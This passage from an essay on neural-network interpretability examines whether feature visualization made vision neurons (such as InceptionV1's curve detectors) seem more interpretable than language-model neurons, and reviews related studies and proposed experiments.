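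2. Having feature visualization as well leads researchers to label more units, or to feel surer of their labels.
3. The added labels or confidence don't come with better predictions of how the units respond.
4. So part of the reported gap between vision and language comes from the tools.

Call this the inflation argument. None of its steps is far-fetched, but only the first has good direct evidence behind it.

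### How well each step is supported

Researchers did have feature visualization as an extra tool in the work that gave vision networks their good reputation. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* even uses the visualizations in place of names, because hundreds of index numbers are hard to remember. The people who rated language neurons for Elhage and colleagues in 2022 had only shaded snippets of text.

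Recent vision work fits the premise less well, because some of it doesn't use feature visualization. Zimmermann and colleagues used only photographs in their survey of 835 image networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) considers feature visualization but sets it aside as less effective than strongly activating images. The inflation argument therefore applies mainly to the reputation InceptionV1 earned between about 2017 and 2021.

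Nobody appears to have run the obvious test of whether adding optimized images to photographs produces more labels or more confidence. In that test, some labelers would see only photographs for a set of vision units, while others would see photographs and optimized images for the same units. Researchers would then compare how many units each group labeled and how confident they were.

The nearest evidence points the other way, since participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues were more confident with photographs than with optimized images. But that study compared the two tools, whereas the premise is about adding one to the other. Its main comparison of confidence also covers only the trials that participants got right, while overconfidence depends on how sure people are when they are wrong. Participants were also told after every trial whether they had chosen correctly, which should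 have limited their confidence, and a researcher labeling a hidden unit gets no such feedback.

Researchers treat the combination of feature visualizations and dataset examples as reassuring. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, argues that the two are "collectively strong evidence of what a neuron does". It adds that OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of both, shows them in a few seconds, and that the researchers understood the basics of curve neurons at first glance. This supports the claim about confidence, although they might have felt just as sure with dataset examples alone.

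The occlusion study provides some indirect support for the claim that the extra confidence is unearned. People who saw both kinds of image predicted no better than people who saw only one kind, though neither group had to write labels. Testing the claim directly would require collecting the labels that researchers wrote only because they had an optimized image, and trying those labels on new inputs.

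Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish how large the effect is. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that exemplars mislead people about equally in both fields. Text exemplars have misled people badly. Lists of top sentences for arbitrary directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for its neurons, and GPT-4's best-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were often wrong. If text exemplars lead to more false labels than photographs do, language neurons look more interpretable than they are, which could partly offset the effect of the extra tool in vision.

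### Wrong labels, missed labels and slow reading

The inflation argument runs together effects that need different corrections. Imagine a vision network and a language model with 100 units each. In both, 50 units have a meaning that fits into a short phrase, so neither network is really easier to understand. These invented numbers show how many units researchers might label under different conditions:

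| Network and conditions | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Units labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, photographs and optimized images | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Vision, photographs only | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Language, snippets with unlimited time | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Language, snippets with two minutes per unit | 30 | 8 | 38 |

The first and last rows differ by 16 units. The optimized images account for half of this gap, having led to four wrong labels and four correct ones that language researchers might also have found with a comparable tool. The other eight are correct labels that the language raters missed because they ran out of time. Only the four wrong labels, a quarter of the gap, make vision units look more interpretable than they are.

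Optimized images have suggested wrong labels. The first optimized image for mixed4a unit 143 pointed to the tops of dog heads, but the unit responds to fur more generally. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case from CLIP. The optimized image for one feature contains a crowd of people, but the photographs that activate it most suggest that it responds to many copies of any kind of object. In both cases, the researchers had other images to compare and didn't keep the first label. A wrong label is more likely to go unnoticed if nobody checks the photographs, or if the photographs happen to fit it too. InceptionV1 processes optimized images differently from photographs in most of its layers, which is a reason to worry about wrong labels, but nobody has counted how many there are.

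Text optimization has also improved a few labels that were based on exemplars alone, such as those for Pythia's "for example" neuron and the supposed detector of recent celebrities. These corrections did not increase the number of labeled units, and Pythia's neuron 1000 in layer 3 remained hard to interpret even after optimization. A better tool for text might therefore improve existing labels more than it adds new ones.

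A short time limit would hurt language units more than vision units even if feature visualization did not exist, because people can look over nine photographs in seconds but need many minutes to read twenty passages. The way researchers display exemplars also matters within vision. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that whole photographs often reveal little about features in early layers, because such a feature may respond to a single small patch. When the researchers displayed the most strongly activating patches, they found these features consistently interpretable.

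One disadvantage of pictures is that people can see a pattern without being able to name it. The same paper describes features in the middle layers that respond to the narrow space between two objects, or to geometric arrangements such as vanishing points. Partly for this reason, it describes vision models as harder to interpret than language models. Its other reasons concern tracing computations through the network, which is difficult because an image has hundreds of patches and the task isn't clearly defined. Vision models may therefore look more interpretable in studies of whether a unit has a visible pattern, and language models in studies that require a written label.

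### When the extra tool makes units look worse

People did well on vision units without optimized images, choosing correctly about 80% of the time on random units from nine networks. In direct comparisons, photographs helped people more than optimized images did. If vision networks owed their reputation for interpretability to feature visualization, their units should have been much harder to predict without it.

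This is a good objection to the idea that vision labels depend on the extra tool. It is a weaker objection to the claim about confidence, because a person can match photographs without having a label, and an optimized image might still make researchers more confident in the labels they write.

Feature visualization can also rule out a simple label, as it did in *Feature Visualization* for mixed4e unit 55, which responds to both cats and cars.

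Ghiasi and colleagues got a similar result with vision transformers. When they optimized images for the attention layers' keys, queries and values (the vectors that determine what information moves between positions), they got mostly high-frequency static. They concluded that these vectors pack too many features into 768 numbers. A researcher who had seen only photographs might have judged those units more interpretable, so here the extra tool made them look less so.

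Nobody has counted how many labels feature visualization adds or how many it removes, so it is unknown whether it raises the total. The published examples can't settle this because researchers choose them to illustrate a point.

### The curve detectors

Critics of vision labels also have to deal with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose label Cammarata and colleagues checked in several ways. They focused on unit 3b:379, one of ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. They also separated four claims that people tend to combine when they call a neuron a curve detector:

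- It responds to the curve itself, not to something that usually appears with curves.
- It responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their color, brightness or texture.
- It has no meaningful second function.
- Together with the other curve neurons, it covers every orientation.

Most of their checks would have been possible without feature visualization:

| Check | Result | Possible without feature visualization? |
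|---|---|---|
| Optimize several images and reward differences between them | Curves every time | No |
| Sample photographs from the whole activation range | Clear curves at the top, flawed curves lower down, mostly straight lines or no arcs near zero | Yes |
| Trace responses back to units in the previous layer | Curves caused the responses | The calculation is, but the pictures that display it are not |
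| Sort more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations | The strongest responses were to curves | Yes |
| Vary the orientation of natural images | Each neuron responds most around one angle | Yes |
| Draw curves with different radii, orientations, colors and fills | Strong responses at the preferred orientation, over a wide range of radii | Yes |
| Draw angles and gradually round them off | Stronger responses as the shape gets closer to a curve | Yes |

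The drawings are especially persuasive. Plain drawings of curves, without clocks, raised the activation of 3b:379 as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. A researcher with only exemplars might have called the neuron a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks. A follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), describes artificial curve neurons that researchers built by hand from the ideas they had found in InceptionV1's weights. These neurons responded to drawn curves much like the real ones.

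The claim that the neuron has no second function depends more on feature visualization. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, and most of those activations are weak. To judge how much the weak ones matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation level by its size and frequency. Images sorted as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the weighted total. The researchers suggest that the rest comes from sorting errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

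Cammarata and colleagues' evidence for sorting errors is that many of the supposedly unrelated images contain faint curves. They made these curves visible by tracing the response back to the previous layer and optimizing a picture of the result. Cammarata, who sorted the photographs, had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some faint curves were real. A skeptic could reasonably want a second person to re-sort the photographs, or a test with faint curves drawn on plain backgrounds, neither of which would require an optimized image.

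In the drawings, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore accurately describes what the neuron generally does, but doesn't predict every response.

For another unit, 4a:406, exemplar photographs were more informative than its responses to curves. The unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other orientations, which was confusing. The photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained all three responses.

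The curve study shows that a label based on a quick look at both tools can be right. It is weaker evidence about the roughly 3,000 InceptionV1 neurons that Olah's team felt they understood. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw and only a modest step from edges, which most researchers already agreed that networks detect. They then spent months studying ten neurons. A fairer test of quick labels would check a random sample of labeled neurons, even if each one got much less attention.

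Researchers who study language models could run most of the same checks today. They can sort snippets by hand without seeing the activations, or write sentences that differ in only one property. For the "for example" neuron, they could vary the language, the spelling and the position of the phrase. The shortage of optimized text makes it harder to come up with a label, but researchers can still test one.

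### Networks that change one thing at a time

Transformers may be harder to interpret than convolutional networks whichever tool is used, because attention layers mix information from many positions before it reaches an MLP neuron. Language models may also represent more features per neuron than image classifiers do, which would make more of their neurons polysemantic.

InceptionV1 and a language model differ in architecture, training data and available tools, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the tools from these explanations. Some less familiar cases hold one or more of these factors fixed.

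**Vision transformers** apply a language model's architecture to images. Ghiasi and colleagues found that optimization worked for the units inside the MLP layers, which they call feed-forward layers, but failed for keys, queries and values. Across 38 models, the images progressed from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. Each image took at most 90 seconds, far less time than most text searches take.

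Optimized images are also available for vision transformers, but their MLP neurons don't seem to have gained the reputation for clarity that convolutional neurons have. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the internal organization of those MLP neurons as relatively unexplored, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. This suggests that architecture matters and that optimized images are not the main reason vision neurons seemed clear.

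The evidence is weak, however. A tool can't make a network look more interpretable if few people use it. In the study of nine networks, people who saw photographs did worse on a vision transformer than on InceptionV1, but they also did worse on ConvNeXt, which is convolutional. In the 2025 paper on residual replacement models, people judged whether they could interpret 640 examples per layer, without knowing which were neurons and which were sparse autoencoder features. Both the authors and 16 people from outside the field found the features clearer in every layer. But the neurons in this comparison appear to be entries in the vector that passes from layer to layer, and such entries have less reason to be meaningful than MLP neurons.

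Ghiasi and colleagues' results also show that feature visualization doesn't always produce clear pictures. Using the same network, images and method, they got readable pictures for the 3,072 MLP units in each layer but visual noise for the 768-number attention vectors. They think the larger MLP layers have room to keep features apart. The nonlinear function applied separately to each MLP unit may also help.

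The CLIP examples give some idea of what the optimized images add. For one feature, the optimized image shows skulls and tombstones, while the photographs include zombies and bloody weapons. For another, the optimized image shows a disco ball, and the photographs show speakers, a record player and a performer. The labels "morbidity" and "music" come mainly from the range of photographs, and a researcher with only the optimized images might have chosen "skulls" and "disco balls".

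The 2025 paper on residual replacement models found curve detectors in vision transformers too. Researchers noticed them in strongly activating image patches, then tested them with drawn curves. The detectors are sparse autoencoder features in an early layer. Each responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. Researchers can therefore discover and check "curve detector," the best-known label in vision research, without optimizing images.

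Feature visualization can also fail on a convolutional network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a small one to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, gradient ascent produced only "featureless clouds of color". They tried different amounts of random shifting, a penalty on extreme colors, other objectives, noisier images and new artwork for the game, but none of these helped.

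Their explanation is that the game requires little visual ability. The network can recognize an obstacle from a small arrangement of pixels, and this shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game produces. But gradient ascent searches all possible images, where the shortcut behaves unpredictably.

They still labeled parts of the network from exemplars. They combined the channels of one layer into 16 directions, most of them dominated by a single channel, and looked at the game scenes that activated each direction most. All 16 got a label, such as "coin" or "left edge of box", though one label had a question mark and several offered alternatives.

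Hilton and colleagues then tested two of their labels by changing the network. When they removed the direction for buzzsaws, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left had a similarly targeted effect. The buzzsaw label didn't fully explain how the agent detects buzzsaws, because the original agent failed 32.2% of levels when they were invisible. Even so, this is stronger evidence than most labels have, and it didn't rely on optimized images.

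So the researchers could still label parts of a pixel-based network without feature visualization. But CoinRun is an easy case because it contains only a few kinds of object, all of which have names. The researchers also found the network's other layers much harder to interpret. A working visualization method might have helped, or those layers might have been hard to interpret anyway.

The study also suggests that training data can have a large effect on apparent interpretability. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of game levels, and two researchers judged the main features of each. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. All the networks were convolutional, and the researchers used the same exemplar-based method on each. The judgments were noisy. For one network, one researcher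 accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The researchers also stopped rating when the trend seemed clear. Still, the difference is large enough that it is risky to attribute a gap between InceptionV1 and a language model to tools or architecture without considering their training data.

**Giving a language model image inputs** changes its neurons' exemplars from text to pictures. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A separate network converts a picture into 196 vectors, and a single layer of weights translates these into vectors that GPT-J can take in place of token embeddings. GPT-J then writes a caption. Its own weights stay the same, so its neurons are still ordinary language-model neurons.

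Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, responds to the parts of a picture that show a horse. Its output weights favor words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons like this by estimating which ones contributed most to the first noun in each caption. They kept about half of these, the ones whose output weights mostly favored recognizable English words. This share isn't comparable to the 35% that raters found in ordinary language models, because the neurons were not a random sample and the filter didn't involve human judgment.

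The selected neurons passed two further tests, which again involved no pixel optimization. For all 12 types of object tested, the areas of the picture that activated the selected neurons matched the object's outline better than the areas that activated random neurons. Switching off as many as 6,400 of the highest-ranked neurons lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference.

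At least some neurons in a text-trained transformer can therefore look clear when people see pictures instead of passages. This fits the idea that pictures are easier to take in but doesn't confirm it, because nobody compared picture and text exemplars for the same neurons. That comparison would be useful because if people labeled more of the neurons from pictures than from text, the difference couldn't come from the weights.

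The same system could test the effect of the extra tool on a language model. Researchers should be able to backpropagate from a GPT-J neuron to the pixels of an image, and so optimize an image for a neuron trained only on text. Some labelers would see only photographs, and others would also see the optimized image. Researchers would then have to check the labels on real text, because the image vectors GPT-J receives don't correspond to recognizable words, and a neuron may respond to them for reasons that have little to do with how it responds to sentences.
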